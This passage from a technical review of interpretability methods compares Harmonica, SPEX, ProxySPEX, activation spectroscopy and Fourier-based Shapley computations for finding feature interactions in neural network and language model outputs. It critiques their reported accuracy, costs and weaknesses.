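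The experiments compared Harmonica with LIME, SHAP, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores for pairs, and with two methods that use gradients instead of deletions. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, and Integrated Hessians extends this to pairs. Each method's scores served as the coefficients of a surrogate.

The error is the root mean square of v − g over all masks that remove at most r features, and r is called the radius. These are the results on ImageNet, where "pairs" and "triples" mean terms up to degree 2 and 3:

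| Radius | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Shap, pairs | Harmonica, pairs | Harmonica, triples | Five anchors, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.172 | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.098 |
| 8 | 0.290 | 0.294 | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| 16 (all masks) | 0.326 | 0.312 | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.146 |

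Harmonica with triples has a lower error than all the earlier methods at every radius. Using five anchors reduces the error further, with 685 coefficients compared with 697 for Harmonica with triples. On the text datasets, Harmonica with triples had errors over all masks of 0.092 on SST-2 and 0.048 on IMDb, compared with 0.162 and 0.074 for Faith-Shap.

The paper's headline claim of an error "up to 31.8 times lower" matches its results for Integrated Hessians, although the text attributes it to Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet at radius 1, nine anchors had an error of 0.043, compared with 0.232 for Integrated Gradients (5.4 times higher) and 1.37 for Integrated Hessians (31.8 times higher). If the outputs are probabilities, as the description suggests, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5, so Integrated Hessians is a very weak baseline here. Against SHAP,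 the best of the earlier methods at that radius, the ratio is 2.8.

### Results that favour other methods

Other networks and other ways of filling the removed regions gave a less one-sided picture near the full input.

| Network or fill | SHAP, radius 1 | Harmonica with triples, radius 1 | SHAP, all masks | Harmonica with triples, all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.312 | 0.157 |
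| ResNet-18 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.238 | 0.132 |
| VGG16 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.129 |
| Average pixel value | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.236 | 0.116 |
| Blurred image | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.022 |

SHAP has a lower error than Harmonica at radius 1 in three of the five rows, although it uses only 17 coefficients. Its surrogate is exact on the full image, which is one of the 17 masks in this neighbourhood. Harmonica has almost no data there, since a sample of 2,000 masks drawn uniformly contains on average about 0.5 masks from the neighbourhood.

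Every method has a small error on blurred images, probably because blurring changes the network's output less than the other fills do. The errors are absolute, so they can't be compared from row to row as R² values could.

In the published ImageNet results, Harmonica with pairs had a larger truthful gap for terms up to degree 3 (0.660) than Faith-Shap (0.430) or Shapley–Taylor (0.474). Harmonica with triples had the smallest gap, 0.246. On IMDb, both versions of Harmonica had smaller gaps than every other method.

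None of these gaps is reliable. For a given network and input, the truthful gap differs from the mean squared error by the same amount for every method. Both should therefore rank the methods in the same order, yet Harmonica with pairs has a lower error over all masks than Faith-Shap. The gaps are also too large. Faith-Shap's gap on IMDb is 15.5, while the square of its error is about 0.006. The likely cause is the faulty estimation formula described earlier.

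### Tests on known polynomials

Zhang and colleagues also applied the methods to polynomials of three features whose coefficients they chose. All the methods reproduced a polynomial of degree 1. At degree 2, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap, Low-degree and Harmonica succeeded. At degree 3, they report success only for Faith-Shap, Low-degree and Harmonica.

These tests mainly show which surrogates have enough terms. LIME failed on all eight masks of the degree-2 polynomial, but the linear function it returned was exactly the polynomial's single-feature part, which is the correct result for a method limited to single features.

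The reported failure of Shapley–Taylor at degree 3 looks like a calculation error. With three features and scores for sets of up to three, the index equals the Möbius coefficients, which reproduce any function of three features exactly.

### How much the error measure favours Harmonica

Harmonica minimises squared error on uniformly sampled masks, and the bottom row of the ImageNet table reports this same error for every method. Apart from sampling error and the penalty's bias, no other surrogate with the same terms can achieve a lower error there. Integrated Gradients was not designed to predict outputs on masked inputs.

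A method's error can depend more on how closely its weighting of masks matches the test's than on how many terms it fits. On SST-2, LIME's linear surrogate had an error of 0.132 over all masks, compared with 0.162 for Faith-Shap with pairwise terms. LIME's default weighting is close to the uniform weighting used in the test, unlike Faith-Shap's.

The comparison with LIME doesn't separate the benefit of Harmonica's algorithm from that of its extra terms, because the error tables don't include a version of Harmonica limited to single features. On ImageNet, LIME also fell well short of the best linear fit, perhaps because of its settings. Its error over all masks was higher than SHAP's, even though both surrogates are linear and the best linear surrogate can't do worse than SHAP's.

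Small radii are a fairer test because the masks used for scoring there differ from those Harmonica was fitted to. With triples, Harmonica still had a lower error than all the earlier methods from radius 2 upwards on all three image networks. The results were closer when Harmonica and Faith-Shap both used only pairs. On ResNet-18 and VGG16, Faith-Shap was more accurate at radii 1 and 2, and Harmonica was from radius 4 upwards.

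## Finding interactions among hundreds of features with sparse Fourier transforms

Harmonica needs a complete list of candidate terms before it can fit any of them, and the number of sets of d features chosen from n grows roughly as n^d. Up to degree 5, there are about 79 million terms for 100 features and about 8.3 trillion for 1,000.

If only a hundred or so of these terms have large coefficients, an analyst can search for them without listing every term. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) does this, and Kang and colleagues give its computing time as roughly s × d × n × log n for s large coefficients of degree at most d.

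### Earlier searches for large coefficients

Goldreich and Levin published an algorithm for this kind of search in 1989. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) describes it as a branch-and-bound method. The algorithm uses samples to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients for a family of sets, and discards the family if the sum is below a threshold.

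In "never fails to impress", the squared coefficients sum to 4.5. Sets that contain "never" account for 3.75 and the rest for 0.75, so a threshold of 1 eliminates those. Among the sets with "never", those that also contain "fails" account for 3.125 and the others for 0.625. The last split leaves the pair "never fails" with 3.0625 and the triple with 0.0625. For a single large coefficient among 100 features, this search takes about 200 estimates instead of 2^100.

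Each estimate has to be accurate, because a coefficient of 0.1 has a square of only 0.01. Estimating a total to within 0.005 takes on the order of 40,000 samples if |v| is at most 1, and the search needs a new batch for each feature it considers.

Signal-processing researchers developed a different approach from 2012 onwards, which uses the same network outputs to learn about many coefficients at once. SPEX is based on a 2014 algorithm of this type by Li, Bradley, Pawar and Ramchandran. Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm failed on every problem in their study, so they changed how it chooses masks and identifies terms.

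### Masks that add coefficients together

In SPEX's sign convention, −1 means present, so every parity term equals +1 on the empty phrase. On "never fails", a parity term equals +1 if its set contains both of those words or neither, and −1 if it contains exactly one. Averaging the two scores therefore cancels every term that contains exactly one of the words:

(0 + 2)/2 = 1 = 0.25 − 0.75 + 1.75 − 0.25

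The four numbers on the right are the coefficients of ∅, C, AB and ABC in this convention. Half the difference between the scores, (0 − 2)/2 = −1, is the sum of the other four coefficients. Two runs of the network thus give the sums of two groups of four coefficients. In signal processing, this merging of coefficients is called *aliasing*.

At full scale, SPEX draws eight random masks and combines them in all 256 possible ways. A feature is present in a combination if an odd number of the chosen masks contain it. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform turns the model's 256 outputs into 256 sums of Fourier coefficients. The coefficients of two feature sets fall in the same sum if, for every mask, the numbers of features the sets share with it are both even or both odd.

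With 100 features, each sum contains 2^92 coefficients. A sum is still useful if only one of them is large, because its value is then close to that coefficient. The analyst doesn't yet know which set the coefficient belongs to.

### Identifying the set from changes of sign

To identify the set, SPEX flips the same features between present and absent in every mask and runs the network again. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The table shows how this works for the group that contains ∅, C, AB and ABC.

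| Word flipped | Masks run | Scores | Sum of the group | After subtracting AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no words; "never fails" | 0, 2 | 1 | −0.625 |
| never | "never"; "fails" | −1, −3 | −2 | −0.375 |
| fails | "fails"; "never" | −3, −1 | −2 | −0.375 |
| impress | "impress"; full phrase | 2, 4 | 3 | 1.375 |

The sum changes sign when "never" or "fails" flips, but not when "impress" does, so the dominant set is AB. Averaging the four sums after correcting their signs gives an estimate of 2 for its coefficient. The actual coefficient is 1.75, and the estimate differs because the other coefficients in the group only partly cancel.

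A second grouping, built from the empty phrase and "never", places AB among different sets and gives an estimate of 1.25, so the two estimates average 1.625. Subtracting this average from the first group, with the appropriate sign in each row, gives the last column of the table. The sign in that column changes only when "impress" is added or removed, which identifies C as the next term. Its estimated coefficient is −0.69, compared with the true value of −0.75.

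SPEX repeats these steps across three groupings until it finds no more terms. The sparse Möbius transform also removes known terms to expose others, but it works with conjunctions. This small example uses seven of the eight masks, so it saves only one.

### Why an error-correcting code helps

Flipping one feature at a time would need 215 flips for 215 features, each applied to all 256 masks. Flipping groups of features takes far fewer. If the dominant set is a single feature, eight flips are enough to identify it. Each feature gets a number from 1 to 215, written with eight binary digits, and each flip covers all the features with a 1 in one digit position. The sign changes only when the dominant feature is in the flipped group, so the eight results give the digits of its number.

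A set of several features would produce a mixture of their numbers, so SPEX uses a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, to choose which groups of features to flip. The code gives every set of up to five features a different pattern of signs. For 93 to 215 features, this takes 40 flips. With 215 features there are about 3.7 billion such sets, so any method would need at least 32 yes-or-no answers to tell them all apart.

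Small coefficients in the same group can reverse some of the signs. Kang and colleagues prove that the basic decoder still finds the right set if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This guarantee allows three wrong signs out of 40 for a pair and none for a set of five features. In practice, SPEX also uses the size of each sum. The sign of a sum close to zero is unreliable, so the decoder tries reversing those signs first.

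SPEX accepts a set only if the set belongs to the group in question and its sign pattern closely matches the measured sums. A randomly chosen set would belong to that group with probability 1/256.

For 93 to 215 features, the design uses three groupings, 256 masks in each, and 41 versions of each mask (one unflipped), which makes 31,488 network runs. For about 1,000 to 2,000 features, the number rises only to 43,008. The masks are fixed in advance, so an analyst can run them all in parallel.

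### Accuracy on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. The first is the set of 160 film reviews on which they compared Shapley and Banzhaf scores, with 20 reviews in each of eight length groups. For these reviews, v is DistilBERT's score for the positive class. The other two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, each contain 100 questions, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, answers from a supplied text. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding, and the features are words. For both, v measures how probable the model's original answer is after masking.

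A token for unknown words replaces the removed features. The R² values again come from fresh uniform masks. "Best linear" is the better of LIME and a regression for Banzhaf values, and the last column gives the best of the Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor scores where computing them was feasible.

| Dataset | Features | Average terms in SPEX | SPEX | Best linear | SHAP | Best other interaction score |
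|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| | 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 | – |
| | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| | 128–255 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 | – |
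| | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| | 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| | 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

The reviews of 64 to 127 words provide the clearest evidence for the method. A regression that fits about 100 word weights to about 30,000 masks should come close to the best possible linear surrogate. Its R² of 0.66 is therefore near the limit for any set of word weights, so SPEX's improvement to 0.87 must come from interactions.

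The gap is even larger on short HotpotQA items, 0.87 against 0.38, which fits a task that requires combining facts. But SPEX is hardly necessary there. An input with 14 sentences has 16,384 masks, fewer than the 21,504 runs the main setting allows at that length, so an analyst could run every mask and calculate all the coefficients exactly. On the longest HotpotQA items, where this is impossible, the gap shrinks to 0.10.

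Listing all terms up to degree 2, 3 or 4 works about as well as SPEX when it is feasible. Faith-Banzhaf was slightly more accurate than SPEX on HotpotQA items of 16 to 63 sentences and less accurate on reviews of 32 to 63 words. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still runs when the other interaction methods can't.

For reviews of more than 1,024 words, SPEX used only 82 terms on average, while the linear surrogate used one per word, yet SPEX had the higher R². Most words in such a review appear in few terms or none. SPEX becomes less accurate as reviews get longer, perhaps because more of the variance comes from coefficients too small to stand out in their groups.

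Comparing these methods on uniform masks favours SPEX, as it favoured Harmonica, because nearly all the masks SPEX runs are distributed like uniform ones. In a second test, which stays closer to the original input, the researchers use each method's surrogate to choose a few features whose removal should change the output most, then measure the actual change. With 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as the pairwise methods on reviews and better than all the others on DROP and HotpotQA. However, in a conference poster, Kang and colleagues show changes of only about 0.3% to 1.4% of the original value on the two question datasets, compared with 80% or more on reviews, so SPEX's advantage on questions is small in absolute terms.

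### Why SHAP's R² is negative

An R² of −17 means SHAP's mean squared error is 18 times the variance of v. Shapley values are designed to satisfy efficiency, not to predict v accurately on other masks, but that alone doesn't explain why R² falls so far as the input gets longer.

SHAP's surrogate must match the network on the full and the empty input, so its average prediction over uniform masks is the midpoint of those two outputs. The network's own average can be quite different, for example if a sentiment score is already near its final value with half the words present.

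The variance of v under uniform masks can be very small. Suppose 1,000 words contribute about equally to the difference Δ in v between the full and the empty input. A uniform mask keeps 500 words on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the standard deviation of v is only 1.6% of Δ. If the midpoint misses the average of v by 7% of Δ, the error is 4.4 standard deviations and R² is about −19, even if every word's weight is correct.

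This calculation shows that a modest offset is enough to produce such values, but the published results don't separate the offset's effect from errors in the estimated Shapley values. R² also has no lower limit, so a few inputs can dominate its average. Shapley–Taylor with triples had an average R² of −711 on reviews of 16 to 31 words.

### Comparison with human-marked sentences

HotpotQA includes human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. One question asks which day a magazine comes out but identifies the magazine only by an award nomination, so the reader needs one sentence to find the magazine's name and another to find the day.

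Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the average share of sentences in them that annotators had marked. SPEX scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which used terms up to degree 3, with between 1,344 and 21,504 masks. The poster's scale ends at 30%, so even for SPEX, most of the sentences were apparently unmarked. No method could reach 100%, because three marked sentences form only seven non-empty sets, fewer than the ten interactions scored.

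In one example with 128 sentences, which form 341,376 possible triples, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

The annotators listed sentences without indicating how they should interact. Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that agreement with this list is therefore weak evidence that SPEX has found the right combinations. Yu also co-authored the SPEX paper. Sanchez and Yu judge that SPEX partly meets three of five standards for interpretation methods and doesn't address the other two, which are a shared understanding among users and confirmation by new experiments.

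### The altered trolley problem

One case study comes closer to an experimental check. In the usual trolley problem, someone must decide whether to pull a lever to divert a trolley away from five people. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is already heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might cause physical strain. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

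SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The researchers suggest that the model has overfitted to the standard version of the problem.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test that replaced words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the four words matter together, because the test uses natural text instead of masks.

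The result is harder to reconcile with a simple conjunction, because if the wrong answer required all four words, replacing "trolley" alone should have prevented it. It looks more like a disjunction, in which any of the familiar words is enough to trigger the wrong answer. Synonyms, unlike masks, also preserve most of a word's meaning, so the two tests needn't agree. Replacing four other words, or only "pulling" and "lever", would help distinguish these explanations.

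The same prompt misled Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a different way. The model answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 trials, and SPEX found a strong three-way interaction in the phrase "you haven't yet" from the last sentence. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, although the sentence mentions not having stretched, which should make the correct answer easier. The sentence evidently contributes to the errors, but most of them have another cause.

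Kang and colleagues also explained how a vision-language model described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the image into 48 cells and removed cells by blurring them. Cells showing the dog and cells showing the ball had positive interactions, so the two together made the description more probable than their separate effects would lead one to expect. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other, as expected if the model can recognise the dog from one part.

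### Where the search fails

SPEX depends on sparsity because it can identify a large term only when no other large term shares its group. If 118 large terms fall at random into 256 groups, each has about a 63% chance of being alone in one grouping and a 95% chance of being alone in at least one of three. With 1,000 large terms, the chances drop to 2% and 6%. The algorithm would then find few terms to subtract and make little progress. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity and leave a theoretical analysis of its accuracy to future work.

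A large conjunction causes a different problem. A conjunction of ten features spreads over 1,024 parity terms with tiny coefficients, and more than a third of these terms involve more than five features, which is the most the basic decoder can handle.

A conjunction of twenty features equals 1 on only about one in a million uniformly random masks. Suppose a language model gives its answer only when all twenty steps of an argument are present. A test on 10,000 such masks would have about a 1% chance of including one with all twenty steps. A surrogate could therefore have a high R² and still miss the reason for the answer on the full input. An analyst who suspects such a dependence should also test masks with few deletions.

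The number of network runs is a more immediate obstacle. At one second per run, 31,488 runs in sequence would take almost nine hours for a single explanation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues say in *ProxySPEX* that this many runs can be prohibitive for large models, and their method needs about a tenth as many. Using 16 masks per grouping instead of 256 also reduces the number of runs, to 1,968 for inputs of 93 to 215 features, with some loss of accuracy.

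Another way to reduce computation is to analyse fewer features. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) studies how interactions change during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example answers. It cites sparse transforms as one option, but also argues that a small set of important input variables is often enough to estimate how interactions are distributed. This may be adequate for comparing stages of training, but it can't show whether an omitted word affected a particular answer.

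The models in the SPEX experiments are small by 2026 standards. The R² results come from DistilBERT and a three-billion-parameter Llama, and the case studies add GPT-4o mini and a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. The question-answering prompts also included an instruction to keep answers as short as possible. These experiments don't show whether v is equally sparse for a much larger model or for one that writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

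### Applying the analysis inside a network

The same expansion can describe a network's internal units instead of its inputs. In activation spectroscopy, Reing and colleagues convert each neuron in a layer to +1 or −1 according to its activation and treat the network's output as a function of these bits. A large coefficient on a set of neurons suggests that the network represents something by their joint state, even if no single neuron is informative.

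Most combinations of neuron states never occur when the network processes real data, and the researchers set the function to zero for these. Up to a constant factor, the coefficient on a set of neurons is then the average, over the combinations that do occur, of the set's parity multiplied by the output. It therefore describes an association in the data, whereas a coefficient in a removal-based explanation describes the effect of deleting features.

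Restricting the patterns also makes many sets indistinguishable. In one example with five units, only four of the 32 patterns occur. Unit 3 matches the output perfectly, but so do unit 4, the product of units 1 and 2, and the products of five larger sets, including the set of all five units. Earlier work on dependent features also found that coefficients aren't unique when some patterns are missing.

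Reing and colleagues deal with this by modifying the Goldreich–Levin search. Before adding a unit to a set, the algorithm checks whether combinations of the units already in the set predict the new one, and leaves it out if they do. This favours the simplest of the equivalent sets.

One test of activation spectroscopy used a known function of four bits with 96 irrelevant bits added. Each method's error was the distance between its importance scores and the true influences. With 1,000 samples per estimate, activation spectroscopy had an error of 0.04, and the best alternative, a gradient method, had an error of 0.25. With 50 samples, the errors were 0.19 and 0.25. The test favours activation spectroscopy because influence is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients, which the other methods aren't designed to estimate.

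On a handwritten-digit classifier, the method selected sensible pixels, such as those in the middle bar that distinguishes an 8 from a 0. For an internal layer, it returned smaller sets of neurons when the network was trained with more dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. The researchers had expected this, since dropout makes a network less likely to rely on many neurons at once.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. In a RoBERTa model that classifies emotions, the search found sets of up to four neurons. Changing the neurons in at least one of these sets altered the classification in 32.4% of cases. Without a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, it's hard to say whether this is a large effect.

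For one input sentence, changing a single neuron altered the predicted emotion, but changing it together with two others did not, as one would expect if the neurons offset each other. Changing one neuron and changing its group gave different results in only 0.96% of cases. By this test, the neurons' joint state rarely affected the classification in ways that changing individual neurons would have missed.

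Converting each activation to one of two values may also discard important information. Reing and colleagues found that every pattern of bits in their experiments corresponded to a single vector of activations. This is weak evidence that nothing important is lost, because a layer with hundreds of neurons will rarely produce the same pattern twice, whether or not the exact activation values matter.

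## Reading the coefficients off a fitted tree ensemble

SPEX runs the network tens of thousands of times for one explanation. A few thousand runs are often enough if an analyst trains a simpler model to predict v from the mask and then computes that model's Fourier coefficients. Decision trees work well for this because their coefficients can be computed directly from their structure, without a table of 2^n outputs.

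### The coefficients of a single tree

Each test in a decision tree on masks checks whether one feature is present, and the matching branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path. This depth-2 tree for "never fails to impress" tests "never" and then "fails", and each of its leaves holds the average score of the masks that reach it.

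| "never" | "fails" | Scores of the masks | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 2, 4 | 3 |
| present | absent | −1, −1 | −1 |
| absent | present | −3, −1 | −2 |
| absent | absent | 0, 2 | 1 |

A leaf contributes its value times one factor for each test on its path: (1 + x_i)/2 if the feature must be present and (1 − x_i)/2 if it must be absent. The product of these factors is 1 on the masks that reach the leaf and 0 on the rest. The first leaf contributes

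3 · (1 + x_A)/2 · (1 + x_B)/2 = 0.75 + 0.75x_A + 0.75x_B + 0.75x_A x_B

A leaf at depth d therefore expands into 2^d parity terms, each involving at most d features. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so its expansion has degree at most d and at most 4^d nonzero coefficients.

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, use a known recursion that works upwards from the leaves. In the example, the branch with "never" present is 1 + 2x_B, and the branch with it absent is −0.5 − 1.5x_B. Half the sum of the two branches gives the terms without x_A, and half their difference gives the terms with it:

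0.25 + 0.25x_B + 0.75x_A + 1.75x_A x_B

These are v's coefficients on the same four sets, because averaging over "impress" removes only the terms that contain it. The tree's R² is 0.83. The recursion also shows that the true maximum is below the bound of 4^d. Because the two branches always share the constant term, the maximum is (4^d + 2)/3, which is 6 for depth 2 and 1,366 for depth 6.

Fitting algorithms build trees greedily. At each node, they choose the test that most reduces the squared error. With all masks as data, testing feature i at the root reduces the mean squared error by f̂({i})², so "never" and "impress" tie as the first test. If the algorithm picks "impress" and then tests "never" in both branches, the tree misses the pair "never fails" and has an R² of only 0.27.

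Gradient boosting makes up for such choices by adding trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Here the second tree tests "fails" and then "never", and the sum of the two trees has an R² of 0.97. Each coefficient of an ensemble is the sum of the corresponding coefficients of its trees, so it is also exact.

### How ProxySPEX works

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, applies this to language models in four steps:

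1. Draw masks uniformly and run the network on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, using cross-validation to choose the depth, the number of trees and the learning rate.
3. Calculate the ensemble's Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests on film reviews and image captions.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

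The number of masks is α · n · log₂ n, with α between 2 and 8. For 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX in its main setting.

The trees determine which terms enter the surrogate. The refit can correct the size of their coefficients but can't add a term that is absent from the trees. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, has the same limitation.

### Large interactions with large subsets

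Greedy fitting works well on a function such as x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3. The term x_1 makes feature 1 a useful first test. Once that test fixes x_1, the term x_1 x_2 acts as a single-feature term in x_2, so feature 2 is a useful second test, and feature 3 follows in the same way. ProxySPEX relies on networks having this hierarchy, in which a big set with a large coefficient has some subsets with large coefficients too.

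Butler and colleagues measure it by taking the k feature sets with the largest coefficients and checking which of their subsets are also among the k. The running example shows how their three measures differ. Its three largest coefficients belong to "never fails", "never" and "impress", and the constant can count as the fourth because it ties with four others for that place.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
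|---|---|---|
| Staircase rate | Sets that can grow from the empty set, one feature at a time, without leaving the list | 4 of 4 |
| Direct subset rate | Average share of a set's one-feature-smaller subsets that are on the list | 7/8 |
| Strong hierarchy rate | Sets with every subset on the list | 3 of 4 |

The pair "never fails" lowers the last two values because "fails" has a coefficient of only 0.25 and isn't on the list. The pair still passes the staircase test through "never", and one such route is enough for a greedy tree.

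The researchers took 20 samples from a review task and a captioning task and ran SPEX until its surrogate had an R² above 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every k they tried, and the staircase rate was nearly 100%. The strong hierarchy rate was lower and fell as k grew.

These rates are easier to achieve than they look. A list of single features plus the constant scores 100% on all three measures without containing any interaction, because a single feature's only proper subset is the empty set. The measurement also covers only inputs that SPEX could already explain well, and neither model tested generates text.

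Conjunctions plausibly explain the pattern. The parity expansion of a conjunction has equally large coefficients on every subset of its features, so a network that responds to several words appearing together will look hierarchical in this basis.

### Accuracy and cost of ProxySPEX

The main experiments covered four datasets. LASSO, a linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty, served as the single-feature baseline.

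| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | Llama |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | Llama |
| MS-COCO captions | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | CLIP |

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. For the two question-answering datasets, the main text names Llama models with eight billion parameters, but the appendix names Llama-3.2 with three billion.

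Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, depending on the number of masks (the abstract gives 20%). ProxySPEX kept improving as masks were added, but LASSO stopped because a linear surrogate can't improve once its weights are accurate. With the same masks, SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the largest sample sizes.

The claim of ten times fewer network runs than SPEX is based on the reviews and captions, where both methods eventually reach the same R². Fitting the trees also takes time, so the speedup is smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the larger CLIP model. It would be closer to tenfold for a network that takes a second per run.

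Butler and colleagues also used each surrogate to find the features whose removal would change the output most. This search becomes a linear integer program when the sparse surrogate is written in terms of conjunctions, and standard software can solve it. In the preprint, they report that removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by single-feature methods. In the abstract published at NeurIPS, they replace that figure with a claim that the method approximates the features' Shapley values at scale.

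### Training images and attention heads as features

The method needs only a function of subsets, so the features don't have to be parts of an input. In one case study, the features are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and v is the margin by which a network trained on a subset of the images favours the correct class of one test image. Computing each value of v requires training a network from scratch, and Butler and colleagues used 300,000 such results from earlier work.

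For 60 test images, ProxySPEX returned some pairs of near-duplicates, whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and others that helped the network more together than separately. The evidence is mostly visual. The researchers call their rule for identifying the second kind a heuristic and note that in one case it selected redundant bird images.

The study of attention heads includes a better test. Attention heads pass information between words in a language model, and removing a head here means setting its output to zero. Butler and colleagues took three groups of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 96 heads in each group, and let v be the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They ran 5,000 random subsets for each group, which took about two and a half hours, and used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep.

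On 111 other questions, the models pruned this way were more accurate than both those pruned with LASSO and the best of 5,000 random choices. With so few questions, each accuracy has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so the consistent ranking across layers and pruning levels is more convincing than any one difference. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variance in the later layers.

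### One expansion for many explanations

ProxySPEX starts again for each new input. If a model takes a fixed list of binary features, the analyst can instead expand the model itself once and use that expansion to explain every input. Gorji and colleagues compute the expansion with a sparse Fourier transform for neural networks and the exact recursion for trees, then calculate each input's Shapley values from a closed formula.

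Let h be the model, u the input to explain and b a case from the data that supplies the replacement values. Here χ_S is the product of the input's own ±1 codes over S. Removing a feature on which u and b agree changes nothing, so over the masks of u the term on S acts as a parity term on D, the features in S on which the two cases differ. Applying the earlier Shapley rule for parity terms gives

Shapley(i) = average over b of Σ 2ĥ(S)χ_S(u)/|D|

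where the sum runs over the sets S whose D contains i and has odd size. If b differs from u in every feature, D equals S and the formula reduces to the earlier one for Shapley values. The work is proportional to the number of features times the number of replacement cases times the number of terms, and the parts can run in parallel.

Gorji and colleagues tested this on three protein datasets and one dataset of GPU settings, with 13 to 236 binary features. The models were fully connected neural networks for the two smallest datasets and tree ensembles for the others. The method was 10 to 10,000 times faster than an improved version of KernelSHAP. On the neural networks, it was 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLift and more accurate, although DeepLift uses the network's internal activations. FastSHAP, which trains a network to output Shapley values directly, was about as fast but less accurate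 in three of the four cases.

These savings come from computing the expansion once and reusing it for many explanations, so an analyst who needs only a few saves much less. The approach also doesn't transfer easily to text, where position 12 holds a different word in each review. For exact calculations on tree models, its advantage over other fast methods shrinks as the trees get deeper, as the 4^d bound predicts. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2025) similarly spreads its initial computation over many explanations of biological sequence models.

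A sparse expansion omits some terms, and *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) bounds the resulting error in SHAP values by the energy of those terms. For deletion masks, the worst-case error is large because Shapley values depend heavily on masks that uniform sampling rarely draws. With twenty features, a surrogate with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 over uniform masks can give a Shapley value that is off by about 1.

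### ProxySHAP: exact scores plus a correction

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this error with ProxySHAP, which extends RegressionMSR's correction from single features to interactions. The scores are linear in v, so if t is the fitted tree ensemble,

score of v = score of t + score of (v − t)

ProxySHAP calculates the score of t exactly and estimates the score of the residual v − t from the sampled masks.

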